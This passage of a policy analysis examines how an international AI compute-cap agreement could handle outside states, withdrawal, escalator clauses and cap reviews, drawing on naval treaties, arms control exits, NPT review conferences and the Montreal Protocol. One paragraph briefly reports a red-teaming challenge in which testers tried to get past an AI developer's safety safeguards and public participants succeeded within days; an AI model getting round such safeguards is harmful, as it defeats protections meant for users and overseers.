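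The three signed a protocol on 30 June that set the limit at 45,000 tons and kept guns at 16 inches. Hansard (1938) records that the First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, told Parliament the same day that Britain had wanted a lower figure, would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being, and hoped other European navies would do the same. France had already promised to keep to the old limit as long as no other continental power exceeded it, according to *The French Minister for Foreign Affairs (Paul-Boncour) to the American Ambassador*.

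### Did the clauses save the treaty?

Article 25 kept the members working together. Without it, the United States would have had to break the treaty or find another legal excuse, because it had no right to withdraw. Instead it negotiated for three months and accepted a limit it had not wanted. Britain signed a matching protocol with Germany on the day the members agreed to the new limit, and soon afterwards signed others with the Soviet Union and Poland. Italy joined the treaty after the limit had gone up. UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) dates Italy's accession to 2 December 1938.

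There is less evidence that the clauses preserved much restraint. Hull chose 45,000 tons after a study of American needs, so the new limit let the United States build about what it wanted. Not every signatory kept to the figures, either. Germany declared its battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but it came to more than 40,000. The treaty effectively ended when war broke out in September 1939, more than three years early.

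The members' suspicion of Japan was correct. In November 1937, Japan secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. This was months before the members invoked Article 25, so the escalator clause did not cause Japan to build the ship. But the members did not know the ship's size, so they set their new limit far too low to match it.

The naval clauses preserved a forum and some common rules for another fourteen months, but the limit changed to what the strongest member wanted. Similar clauses could still be useful in an AI agreement. If the United States and China kept exchanging information and admitting inspectors while they raised a cap, they would be less likely to misjudge each other than if both had walked out. However, the raised cap might no longer prevent the training runs they had feared.

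### Leaving for "extraordinary events"

Many modern arms control treaties let a party withdraw, usually if it decides that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty ..." of its country. It must give notice and often has to explain what the events were. Other parties can dispute its reasons, but the words "if it decides" leave the judgement to the withdrawing party.

American negotiators had outsiders in mind when they helped write this formula for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. A 1962 draft by the United States and Britain would have let a party leave if a non-party's tests threatened its security. China, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in October 1964. No party left, though China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980. The treaty's members were far ahead of China and could still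 test underground, so they could stay without losing their lead. A compute cap would be harder to sustain if it left members no legal way to keep up with outsiders.

#### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their defences against long-range missiles. President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. He argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states, none of which was a party to it. He also cited the end of the Soviet Union and the change in relations with Russia.

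The treaty had no safeguarding clause allowing both countries to build a larger defence against small outside arsenals. Such a clause might have kept some limits between them, but it would have been hard to design because an interceptor that can stop a North Korean missile may also be able to stop a Russian one. The exit also affected START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II the day after the exit took effect.

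#### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Other countries remained free to build them. In 2007 the United States and Russia invited others to accept the same ban, but none did. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Harry Harris, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the treaty if China were a party.

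The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the INF Treaty, and it left in August. Its formal reason was that Russia had broken the treaty by fielding a banned missile. China's absence from the treaty was an additional argument, and it is hard to judge how much it mattered. A clause letting both parties match China's missiles in Asia might have removed that argument, but it would not have settled the dispute with Russia. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned, so it had clearly used the notice period to prepare.

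#### North Korea

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice to withdraw. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and said it needed to give only one more day's notice, since the earlier notice period had almost run out. Many parties still do not accept that it left lawfully.

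North Korea gave hostile American policy as one of its reasons for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it was not reacting to an outsider that had overtaken it. It had operated a reactor and separated plutonium while it was a member, and it kept both when it left. In 2009 the UN Security Council responded to this problem in Resolution 1887 by encouraging countries that sell nuclear equipment to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer abandons its inspection agreement.

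#### The Mine Ban Convention

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the convention banning anti-personnel landmines. All five border Russia, which is not a party and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Their withdrawals, the first in the convention's history, took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, after the required six months. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the convention.

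These states left because Russia's invasion of Ukraine convinced them that they might have to fight it. Russia was already outside the convention when they joined, so its absence alone did not drive them out. The convention bans mines outright and does not allow reservations, so a government that wanted to stockpile some for its eastern border had to leave. A safeguard clause allowing mines for states with a threatening neighbour might have kept the five inside, with a duty to report their mines and clear them after a war. Supporters of the ban could reply that such a clause would have made mines acceptable again, and that the stigma against them is much of what the convention achieves.

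Ukraine could not leave the convention, because a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is in an armed conflict. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the convention, although the text does not provide for suspension. Drafters of an AI agreement might take this as a warning that a government barred from withdrawing when it feels most threatened will look for another way out.

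#### Changed circumstances

A treaty with no withdrawal clause is harder to leave. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a party can cite a fundamental change of circumstances as grounds for leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The old circumstances must also have been an essential basis for their consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining duties. Courts read this narrowly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that political, economic and environmental changes allowed it to leave a treaty on Danube dams.

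Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members is a likely case for Article 62. But members could hardly claim that they had not foreseen this, since an outsider's progress is one of the most discussed dangers of a partial agreement. Any clause about outsiders would be further evidence that they had foreseen it. Drafters who want members to be able to respond should include that right in the agreement.

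### Four months or twelve

Finke would let a member leave because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre also takes four months, so a member that gave notice on the day a third state started to build would be free of the agreement when the site opened. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010.

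The notice period would have to change with construction times. It could be longer if members tracked chips reliably, because they would see the outsider's purchases before it started to build. Finke assumes that members cannot track chips reliably, and that nobody can stop a great power that breaks the agreement. If leaving were too difficult, a frightened government might cheat instead, and the others would get no warning.

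If there were no capable outsider, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. This is an odd precedent, since that treaty had an exit clause and Japan used it. A capable outsider could also appear after the agreement took effect, and adding a clause then would require another negotiation. Drafters could instead include a right to leave that applied only if such an outsider emerged.

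The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, is much stricter. Article XV would require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and surrender its AI chips. This would prevent a state from building up its computing power as a member and then leaving to race, much as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its plutonium. Under Article XII, members could still use force against a state that had left if it tried to build superintelligence.

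A member that fears an outsider wants a short notice period for leaving the agreement, but the other members want time to respond to its departure, because it may be far more dangerous than the outsider. If the United States gave four months' notice and kept its data centres, China would have four months to prepare before the United States could start an enormous training run.

MIRI's design would handle this better, but only if the departing state gave up its chips. A small country might do so under pressure from the United States and China, but it is hard to imagine either of those two handing over equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars to comply with an agreement it was leaving. For them, Article XV probably serves mostly to state that no member may lawfully leave the agreement in order to race. Scher and colleagues expect members to persuade or suppress outsiders, so they see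 less need for an exit. Finke's clause is meant for cases where persuasion and suppression fail.

### A timeline for a gigawatt site

Suppose the third state already has its chips and starts to build a gigawatt data centre in month 0. The site opens in month 4 if it matches the fastest construction so far, or in month 12 if it follows the fastest schedule planned for a site that large. A member detects the work in month 2 and gives notice immediately. The table shows when that member could lawfully exceed the cap. It covers three escalator clauses, two of which include the three-month consultation period from the 1936 naval treaty.

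| Design | If the site opens in month 4 | If the site opens in month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Finke: withdrawal, four months' notice | Month 6, two months late | Month 6, six months early |
| MIRI draft: withdrawal, twelve months' notice | Month 14, ten months late and without chips | Month 14, two months late and without chips |
| Escalator clause triggered by construction | Month 5, one month late | Month 5, seven months early |
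| Escalator clause triggered by a training run over the cap | Month 7, three months late | Month 15, three months late |
| Automatic rise when the site opens | Month 4, on time | Month 12, on time |

A member with more chips may be able to start a short time after an outsider without finishing later. Suppose the outsider's training run takes three months and the member, with three times the computing power, could do the same run in one. If the site opened in month 4, the outsider would finish in month 7. A member that left under Finke's clause could start in month 6 and also finish in month 7. Under an escalator clause triggered by construction, it would finish in month 6. If it had to wait for an actual breach, it would finish in month 8, a month after the outsider.

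These results depend heavily on how soon the member notices construction. If it noticed in month 4 instead of month 2, every design that relies on detecting construction would take two months longer. Members would probably gain more from watching chip sales and building sites closely than from cutting a month off the notice period.

The slower site creates the opposite problem. A clause triggered by construction would raise the member's cap seven months before the outsider could train anything, and the outsider might never finish the site. Members could avoid this by starting the consultation when construction begins but raising the cap no earlier than the day the site opens. The cap would then rise in month 5 for the fast site and month 12 for the slow one. Until then, members could offer the outsider terms for joining.

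#### A low cap changes the calculation

The timeline assumes, as Finke does, that an outsider needs roughly one large data centre to reach the cap. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is far lower. A gigawatt could power very roughly 700,000 H100 chips, which would reach that cap in about half an hour. About 400 H100s could reach it in a month, and they would fit in a room that an outsider could equip in weeks.

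With a cap that low, any notice period based on construction times would be too long, and an escalator clause might trigger constantly. Members would need to either ignore small breaches, perhaps by setting the trigger at a hundred times the cap, or rely on keeping chips away from outsiders. MIRI chooses to restrict chips, which is consistent with its strict withdrawal clause.

### False alarms

In 1938 the members treated silence as evidence, and they happened to be right. The same reasoning could easily mislead members of an AI agreement. A government might refuse to describe a data centre because the site ran military software or held commercial secrets, or because the government resented the question. The site might only run existing models. If the members then raised the cap, they would train more dangerous models to match a project that did not exist.

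The private British offer to Japan suggests a partial remedy. An outsider could clear itself by giving the members its figures in confidence, in return for some information about their own projects. Inspectors could then check the outsider's chips, though nobody proposed inspecting Japanese shipyards. A refusal would not prove the outsider's guilt, but it would give the members more reason to worry than if they had never asked.

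The consultation period also gives members time to correct a mistake, which an automatic clause gives up for speed. Automatic rises make most sense for events that everyone can observe, such as a government's announcement of a training run or its failure to accept the cap by a fixed date. They are much riskier when they depend on secret intelligence about what a building contains.

### Pretexts

The United States had its own reasons to build larger battleships in 1938, and the Japanese threat let it do so lawfully. A government under pressure from its AI companies might likewise welcome an outsider's data centre as a lawful reason to exceed the agreement's limits. Some companies face a similar temptation because they attach conditions to their own safety promises.

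Under Article 25, each member decided for itself how far to depart from the limits. An AI agreement could allow less discretion by letting members match the outsider's largest training run but not exceed it, and by requiring the agreement's technical body to confirm the facts before the cap rose. It could also copy the exception in Article 26, so that one member could not cite another's lawful training as a reason to exceed the cap.

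Neither the United States nor China would be likely to let an international body decide whether it could defend itself, but the body would not need the power to block withdrawal. A member that could not produce evidence that an outsider was catching up could still leave, though it would lose inspections of its rival and the other benefits of membership. That loss would make withdrawing on a pretext less attractive, and a member with a real case would do better to use the escalator clause.

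Another difficulty is that when one member invokes an escalator clause, it frees all the others too. Under Article 25, once one member had given notice, all of them could exceed the limits after three months unless they agreed otherwise. If the United States invoked a similar clause because of a data centre in India, China could train larger models too, and each might worry more about the other than about India. The 1930 rule of proportionate increases limits this somewhat by fixing how much each member may add. Members could also agree to a single larger training run under joint inspection. This would keep pace with the outsider without restarting the race between members, but it would require a great deal of trust at a difficult time.

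### Limits that only rise

The limit on battleship guns rose from 14 to 16 inches and the limit on displacement from 35,000 to 45,000 tons, and neither came down again. The 1936 treaty provided for talks in 1940 on smaller battleships, but war broke out first. A higher limit is hard to reverse because governments and companies spend money on what it allows. A government won't want to scrap a new battleship, and a company that has spent billions on a larger AI model will want to sell it.

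An outsider may also respond to the members' response. After the American notice in 1938, a Japanese news agency reported that naval officers expected to have to build bigger ships if the Americans did, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. The claim was partly an excuse, since the *Yamato* was already under construction. But an outside state that had planned only one large AI model might sincerely decide it needed another in response.

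Drafters could make each rise temporary, so that the old cap returned after six months unless the outsider was still exceeding it. Members would then have to lock away any model they had trained during the rise. They could do this with a model in a guarded data centre, but not with one whose weights a developer had published, so the clause should forbid publication. The outsider could also bring the cap back down by no longer exceeding it, which would give it some reason to negotiate.

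The naval comparison is weakest on whether matching an outsider makes anyone safer. A bigger battleship protected its owner, at least against other battleships. If the main danger of advanced AI is that a rival will gain military power, a bigger model may also protect its owner, and an escalator clause is a sensible precaution. But if the main danger is that nobody can control the model, as MIRI believes, a member that answers one reckless training run with another adds a second run that could cause a catastrophe. Members that hold this view should keep the cap where it is and spend the months before the site opens trying to stop the outsider.

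## How are limits reviewed and changed?

Improvements in algorithms, like an outsider's build-up, give members a reason to change a compute cap. As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute can train more capable models, so a cap left unchanged for a few years will allow models that members had wanted to prevent.

Treaties provide for change in four main ways:

- At a review conference, the parties discuss how the treaty is working. What they agree there does not normally change their legal duties.
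- An adjustment changes a number or a date through a quick procedure that every party accepted when it joined.
- A formal amendment changes the treaty's text, and usually binds only the states that ratify it.
- A fixed term ends the treaty on a set date unless the parties renew it.

### What delay costs

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues uses an estimate that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run at the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP would, after one year, match a run that used three times as much compute at the start. After three years, it would match one that used 27 times as much (3 × 3 × 3). The table shows this factor for different intervals, at this rate and a faster one.

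| Time since members last changed the cap | Efficiency improves threefold a year | Efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 3 | 6 |
| 3 years | 27 | 216 |
| 5 years | 243 | 7,776 |

To keep the same limit on capability after three years, members would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP at the threefold rate, or 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP at the sixfold rate. The second figure is below 10^22 FLOP, and the MIRI draft lets anyone train below that level without approval. At the sixfold rate, an unapproved run after three years could therefore be as capable as a run of more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP today, which the draft would ban.

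Small clusters of chips would also become more dangerous. An owner may keep 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and these would currently take about two years to reach the cap. Three years from now, the same chips could get the same result in 27 days at the threefold rate, or in three or four days at the sixfold rate.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models released up to 2023, in which Ho and colleagues estimated a range from a little under twofold to a little over fivefold a year. Sixfold is therefore pessimistic but not absurd. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured progress appears only in large training runs and that small models have improved far more slowly. If they are right, a low cap may stay effective for longer than the table shows. But these estimates cover only training, and developers have also learned to get better answers from a finished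 model by letting it compute for longer.

#### Why a research ban helps less with outsiders

The MIRI draft's research ban would slow this erosion among members, but an outsider with its own researchers can keep improving its methods. Suppose the ban cuts members' efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year while the outsider's stay at threefold. After three years, the members' methods would be about 3.4 times as efficient as at the start and the outsider's 27 times, so the outsider could match a member's model with an eighth of the computation.

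That is probably too generous to most outsiders, which would have fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments. Even so, members could not judge the danger from outsiders by their own progress. They would also have less evidence, because much of what anyone knows about efficiency comes from published research, and the ban would stop most of that research.

### Reviews by consensus

The NPT relies on review conferences. Article VIII provided for one conference after five years and lets a majority of the parties call more at five-year intervals (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). The treaty does not require the conferences to decide by consensus, but in practice they do.

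Review conferences for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) often fail to agree on a final document. Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* counts substantive final declarations at three of the first five conferences, those of 1975, 1985 and 1995. The parties agreed on final documents again in 2000 and 2010, but not in 2005, 2015 or 2022.

The eleventh conference ended on 22 May 2026 without agreement after four weeks of talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page draft forward because he saw no consensus. An important obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused to accept the sentence and objected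 to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had already removed concerns about North Korea's nuclear programme and a direct call for new arms talks between the United States and Russia, in an effort to reach a text everyone could accept. The conference did settle technical arrangements for the next review, in 2031, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes* (2026). Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the parties still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

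Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that a single regional issue also caused the deadlocks of 2015 and 2022. He concludes that these conferences cannot ignore such issues but should not focus on them. The same could easily happen to an AI agreement. A conference called to lower a cap might spend its four weeks debating whether to condemn a member's air strike on an outsider's data centre.

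Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", but every party still had the same legal duties afterwards. A ban on acquiring nuclear weapons means much the same after a failed conference as before it, whereas a compute cap becomes looser in effect because the same cap allows more capable models each year. Members that want no change can therefore get a looser limit by preventing agreement.

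Formally amending an agreement would be no quicker under rules like the NPT's, which give each recognised nuclear power a veto. The parties to the NPT have never amended it.

### Adjustments by vote

The Montreal Protocol's parties can tighten its limits without waiting for every state. At least every four years they assess the limits with the help of expert panels, which cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and cost of substitutes. Under Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties can then adjust the limits in these steps:

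1. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties try to agree by consensus.
3. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority of those voting can adopt the change. The majority must include most of the developing countries that have extra time to comply and most of the other parties.
4. The change normally takes effect for every party six months after the depositary announces it, including for those that voted against it.

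The parties adjusted the limits in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. Industrialised countries had agreed in 1987 to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. The first two adjustments required them to end almost all use from 1996. The parties have apparently never needed to vote on an adjustment, but a government that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to compromise. The panels also help, because a government that opposes a stricter limit has to answer a published assessment by experts from many countries.

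The original voting rule gave more weight to the heaviest users by requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A 1990 amendment, published by UNEP, replaced that requirement with separate majorities of developing countries and of other countries. For AI, a rule like the original but weighted by computing power would let the United States and perhaps China block any change.

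Adjustments apply only to chemicals that the Montreal Protocol already controls. To control a new one, the parties have to amend the text. An AI agreement could use the same division, so that members could lower an existing FLOP limit by adjustment but would need an amendment to start limiting how people run finished models.

#### Fast for chemicals, slow for AI

The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991 (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). The adjustments adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). Both rounds took about eight months to take effect, so with the six months' notice before the meeting, a change takes at least fourteen months from proposal to effect. In that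 time, AI training would become about 3.6 times as efficient if efficiency grows threefold each year, and about eight times as efficient if it grows sixfold.

Members could shorten each step to a few weeks, since they would be changing one number and not asking factories to switch chemicals. They could also schedule the reductions in the agreement itself, as the Montreal Protocol does for each chemical. A cap that started at 10^24 FLOP and fell by two-thirds each year would roughly cancel threefold annual progress. Members would then need a vote to stop a reduction, so the limit would keep tightening if they deadlocked. If progress were slower than expected, the cap would block some harmless research, which members could allow again later.

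However, this schedule would apply only to members. An outsider with no cap would gain on them faster each year, and the members' developers would object more with each reduction.

### When a term runs out

A fixed term makes an agreement easier to sign, because a government that doubts the danger commits itself for only a few years. It also forces governments to decide whether to renew the agreement, which expires if they cannot agree in time.

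New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Its term was ten years, and it could be extended once by up to five. In 2020 the Trump administration tried to bring China into a new deal before extending the treaty. China, which had a much smaller arsenal, refused. The United States and Russia extended the treaty in early 2021, days before it would have ended. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor.

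The war in Ukraine and the collapse in relations were the main reasons the two governments did not agree on a new treaty. But the expiry date also mattered, because the limits would end without either government having to withdraw or accuse the other of anything. It also gave a member that resented an outsider's absence a chance to delay renewal.

START I, an earlier treaty, expired in December 2009, fourteen months before New START took effect. The United States and Russia promised to continue in its spirit, and neither could have changed the nuclear balance much in that time. In AI, fourteen months is long enough to build a large data centre and train a model in it.

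The NPT also began with a fixed term. Article X required a conference after 25 years, where a majority of the parties could extend the treaty indefinitely or for further fixed periods. In 1995 they made it permanent. States without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to threaten to let the treaty expire if the nuclear powers did not disarm. In return they got stronger reviews and a resolution supporting a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The United States blocked agreement at the 2015 review conference over a proposed meeting on that zone. Weaker members of an agreement should probably be careful about trading a deadline for promises of later talks.

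### MIRI's machinery

The MIRI draft has no end date. The technical body can change definitions and methods, including the training thresholds, but any member of the Executive Council (initially the United States and China) can veto the change. The council can amend the articles by consensus. It must also hold a review conference every three years and invite all parties. Scher and colleagues chose three years because AI develops faster than the fields covered by most treaties, and they concede that the interval may need to be shorter.

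The thresholds can be changed without waiting for the conference, so the factor of 27 applies only if the quicker methods fail, which could happen if the United States and China disagreed about the danger. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but the rule also makes it harder to lower a cap that has become too high. The agreement could require both countries to consent before a threshold is raised, and let the technical body lower one unless both objected.

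Under Article XIII, the technical body can test models that members train within the limits to see how much capability a given amount of computation now produces. This is a sensible way to decide when to lower the cap, but the tests would reveal little about an outsider that had invented better techniques, because members may use only approved techniques for any run above 10^22 FLOP.

### Finke's five-year term

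Finke focuses mainly on how the limits should end. His proposed agreement lasts five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions under which members could safely relax the cap. These conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The members must then agree to them. If they cannot, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

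Finke takes as a model the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which organised research first and left limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses the order, with limits from the first day and the conditions for lifting them later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, given here from most to least important. Accuracy is whether a condition captures the real level of risk, even when companies are working hard to satisfy its wording. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom the condition leaves each state. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before.

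| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the cap has no planned end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
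| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later body sets the condition | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

(For an agreement with no condition, Finke's discussion rates precedent as low, not medium.)

Preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only condition with high accuracy. Scher and colleagues also favour conditions of this kind, including years of success in safety research and an expert consensus that its methods work. But these conditions are hard to turn into a test. Finke describes an attempt by Anthropic to stop a model from giving harmful answers. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get past the safeguards, and none succeeded on every test question. When the company opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that used the first test as its condition would have relaxed the cap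 too early.

The high rating for verifying an absence of incidents seems generous. Finke acknowledges that it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused some harm, and that someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. A period without incidents under strict limits is also weak evidence about what would happen without those limits.

The five-year term has two problems. First, one state could apparently end the agreement after five years by refusing both the conditions and the extension, and developers who expected this would prepare for it. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen group of members might be enough, which would help if the group did not include the state most eager to leave. Second, Finke plans to raise the cap gradually but provides no regular way to lower it. At the threefold annual rate, a run at an unchanged cap after five years would match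 a run 243 times larger at the start.

Most of the conditions for relaxing the limits also don't account for outsiders. Members might be ready to train larger models safely while a state outside the agreement had neither their methods nor their caution. If members relaxed the cap and published what they had learned, that state could use their advances in capability and skip the safeguards. The conditions should therefore cover what outsiders would be able to do after the limits are relaxed.

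### What to measure outside the agreement

A review would need at least three kinds of information about outsiders, starting with how many AI chips they have. Manufacturers' sales records and customs data would give a first estimate, which inspectors could compare with the members' own registers. Smuggling would make that estimate too low, perhaps by a lot.

Locating data centres shows where an outsider could use those chips together. Satellite images, building permits and electricity supplies reveal the large ones. Finke takes his construction times from Epoch AI's public tracking. None of these sources would reliably reveal the few hundred chips that could reach MIRI's cap.

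Members also need to know what the outsider's models can do. They can test any model the outsider releases, and roughly estimate the outsider's efficiency by comparing the model's performance with the computation used to train it. If an outsider's model took 10^24 FLOP to train and performed as well as a member's model that took 10^25, the outsider's methods would be about ten times as efficient. Members that counted only the outsider's chips would underestimate its effective computing power by the same factor. For models the outsider keeps secret, members would have to rely on spies, defectors or guesses.

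Under Article X of the MIRI draft, members' intelligence services would supply much of this information. The article encourages but does not require members to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party states. The technical body must pass everything it receives to the United States and China, but neither country has to share what it knows in return. Other governments could arrive at a review conference knowing far less than these two countries, which make the decision, and either of the two might exaggerate a threat to get a higher cap.

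An expert panel like the Montreal Protocol's would make this harder. It could publish its estimates with a range of uncertainty and examine secret evidence under strict rules without publishing it. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its task is to assess existing research, so it would need access to chip registers and test results to do this job. Outsiders could also contribute. The Montreal Protocol lets non-parties attend meetings as observers, and the MIRI draft lets the council ask them for information. A government that wanted to avoid sanctions might well answer, though its answers would still need to be checked.

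### Would members without a vote stay?

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment normally does not bind a party that has not accepted it. States that joined the MIRI agreement would give up this protection, because the council's amendments would take effect for everyone once its members agreed. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol can also bind parties that have not accepted them, but every party has a vote, and developing countries can block a change if they vote together.

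Even a powerful state may have trouble committing in advance to accept changes. In 2006 an American appeals court refused to treat a later decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties as binding US law, partly because Congress had not approved it. The case concerned exemptions for a pesticide, not an adjustment to the limits, but it still suggests that each member of an AI agreement should pass a law in advance that lets its regulators apply a new cap.

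At first, a country with no large AI developer would give up little, and access to chips might be reason enough to stay in the agreement. It would give up more as the cap fell. A cap of 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP would rule out training runs that cost roughly $25,000 in rented chips, which would affect universities and small companies in many countries. The United States and China would still have the large models they trained before the agreement. A government that had no say in these reductions might leave, or more likely stay and stop enforcing the rules at home.

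Other members would also have reason to fear an increase in the cap. If the United States and China raised it for their own developers, everyone else would face the added danger, and few could use the higher limit. A rule based on the Montreal Protocol's separate majorities would deal with this better, by requiring both countries and most other members to consent to any increase. The two could still lower the cap quickly by themselves in an emergency. They would mainly lose the freedom to loosen the limits together against the wishes of the states they had persuaded to join.

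## What do treaty records and experiments show about participation?

It is hard to tell from a draft AI agreement whether governments would join it or stay in it. Researchers have looked for patterns in participation using computer models, laboratory games and the records of thousands of existing treaties. Most of this work concerns environmental and trade agreements, and the records include no treaty with binding limits on AI because none exists.

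### Do treaties change what states do?

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and pooled the 82 of higher quality. They converted the results to a common scale so that they could compare a change in child labour with a change in pollution. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall.

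Outside trade and finance, the team compared provisions for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, which here includes financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was associated with better results. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort, except in trade and finance.

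That advice goes further than the evidence supports. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the team's published protocol, shows that the team planned the comparison before it had the results, which makes it less likely that it picked out a lucky result afterwards. But Poirier and Hoffman concede that some treaties may only look ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. A study that compares parties with non-parties will also miss any effect a treaty has on outsiders, and a partial AI agreement would depend heavily on such effects.

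The result for oversight and transparency probably means that inspections achieve little when states face no penalty for failing them, so it is not a good argument against inspecting data centres. Members of a compute cap would need both inspections and penalties, because they could not punish a violation they had not detected.

The review also found some sign that treaties negotiated by fewer countries had larger effects, perhaps because negotiators weaken a text when everyone has to agree to it. This modestly supports starting with a small group. Effects were also larger when studies measured them from signature rather than from ratification or entry into force. If signing itself changes behaviour, an American and Chinese declaration could do some good immediately. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change.

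### Easy promises

States mostly keep their treaty promises, and in the early 1990s several scholars concluded that punishment mattered little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states may choose promises they can easily keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it plays easier music.

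A treaty's depth can be defined as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In one illustrative model, two states would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. If one cheats on an agreed cut, the other stops cooperating for a number of periods. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. But as cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the agreement, so even the threat of ending cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

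The exact figures depend on invented assumptions about trade and how much governments value the future. Depth is also hard to measure in real treaties, since nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. Still, the general pattern has some support. In a set of multilateral environmental agreements, the correlation between depth and the extent of enforcement is 0.74, where 1 is the maximum.

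By this definition, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be very deep for the United States and China, because their companies already train larger models. A cap above anything their companies planned to train would be shallow. Both countries would probably comply with it fully, but that would be little evidence of whether they would comply with a stricter one.

The model also assumes that the victim can still punish the cheat afterwards. If a few months of secret training gave one state a lasting military advantage, the threat of future punishment would not deter it. Members would then depend much more on detecting the training run before it finished.

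### Do strict treaties attract fewer members?

Negotiators often assume they must choose between a demanding treaty with few members and a weak one with many. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested this on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They coded the provisions in each text and counted its ratifications up to 2006. Their statistical model accounted for the subject of each treaty and how long it had been open.

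| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement | 6% more | No |
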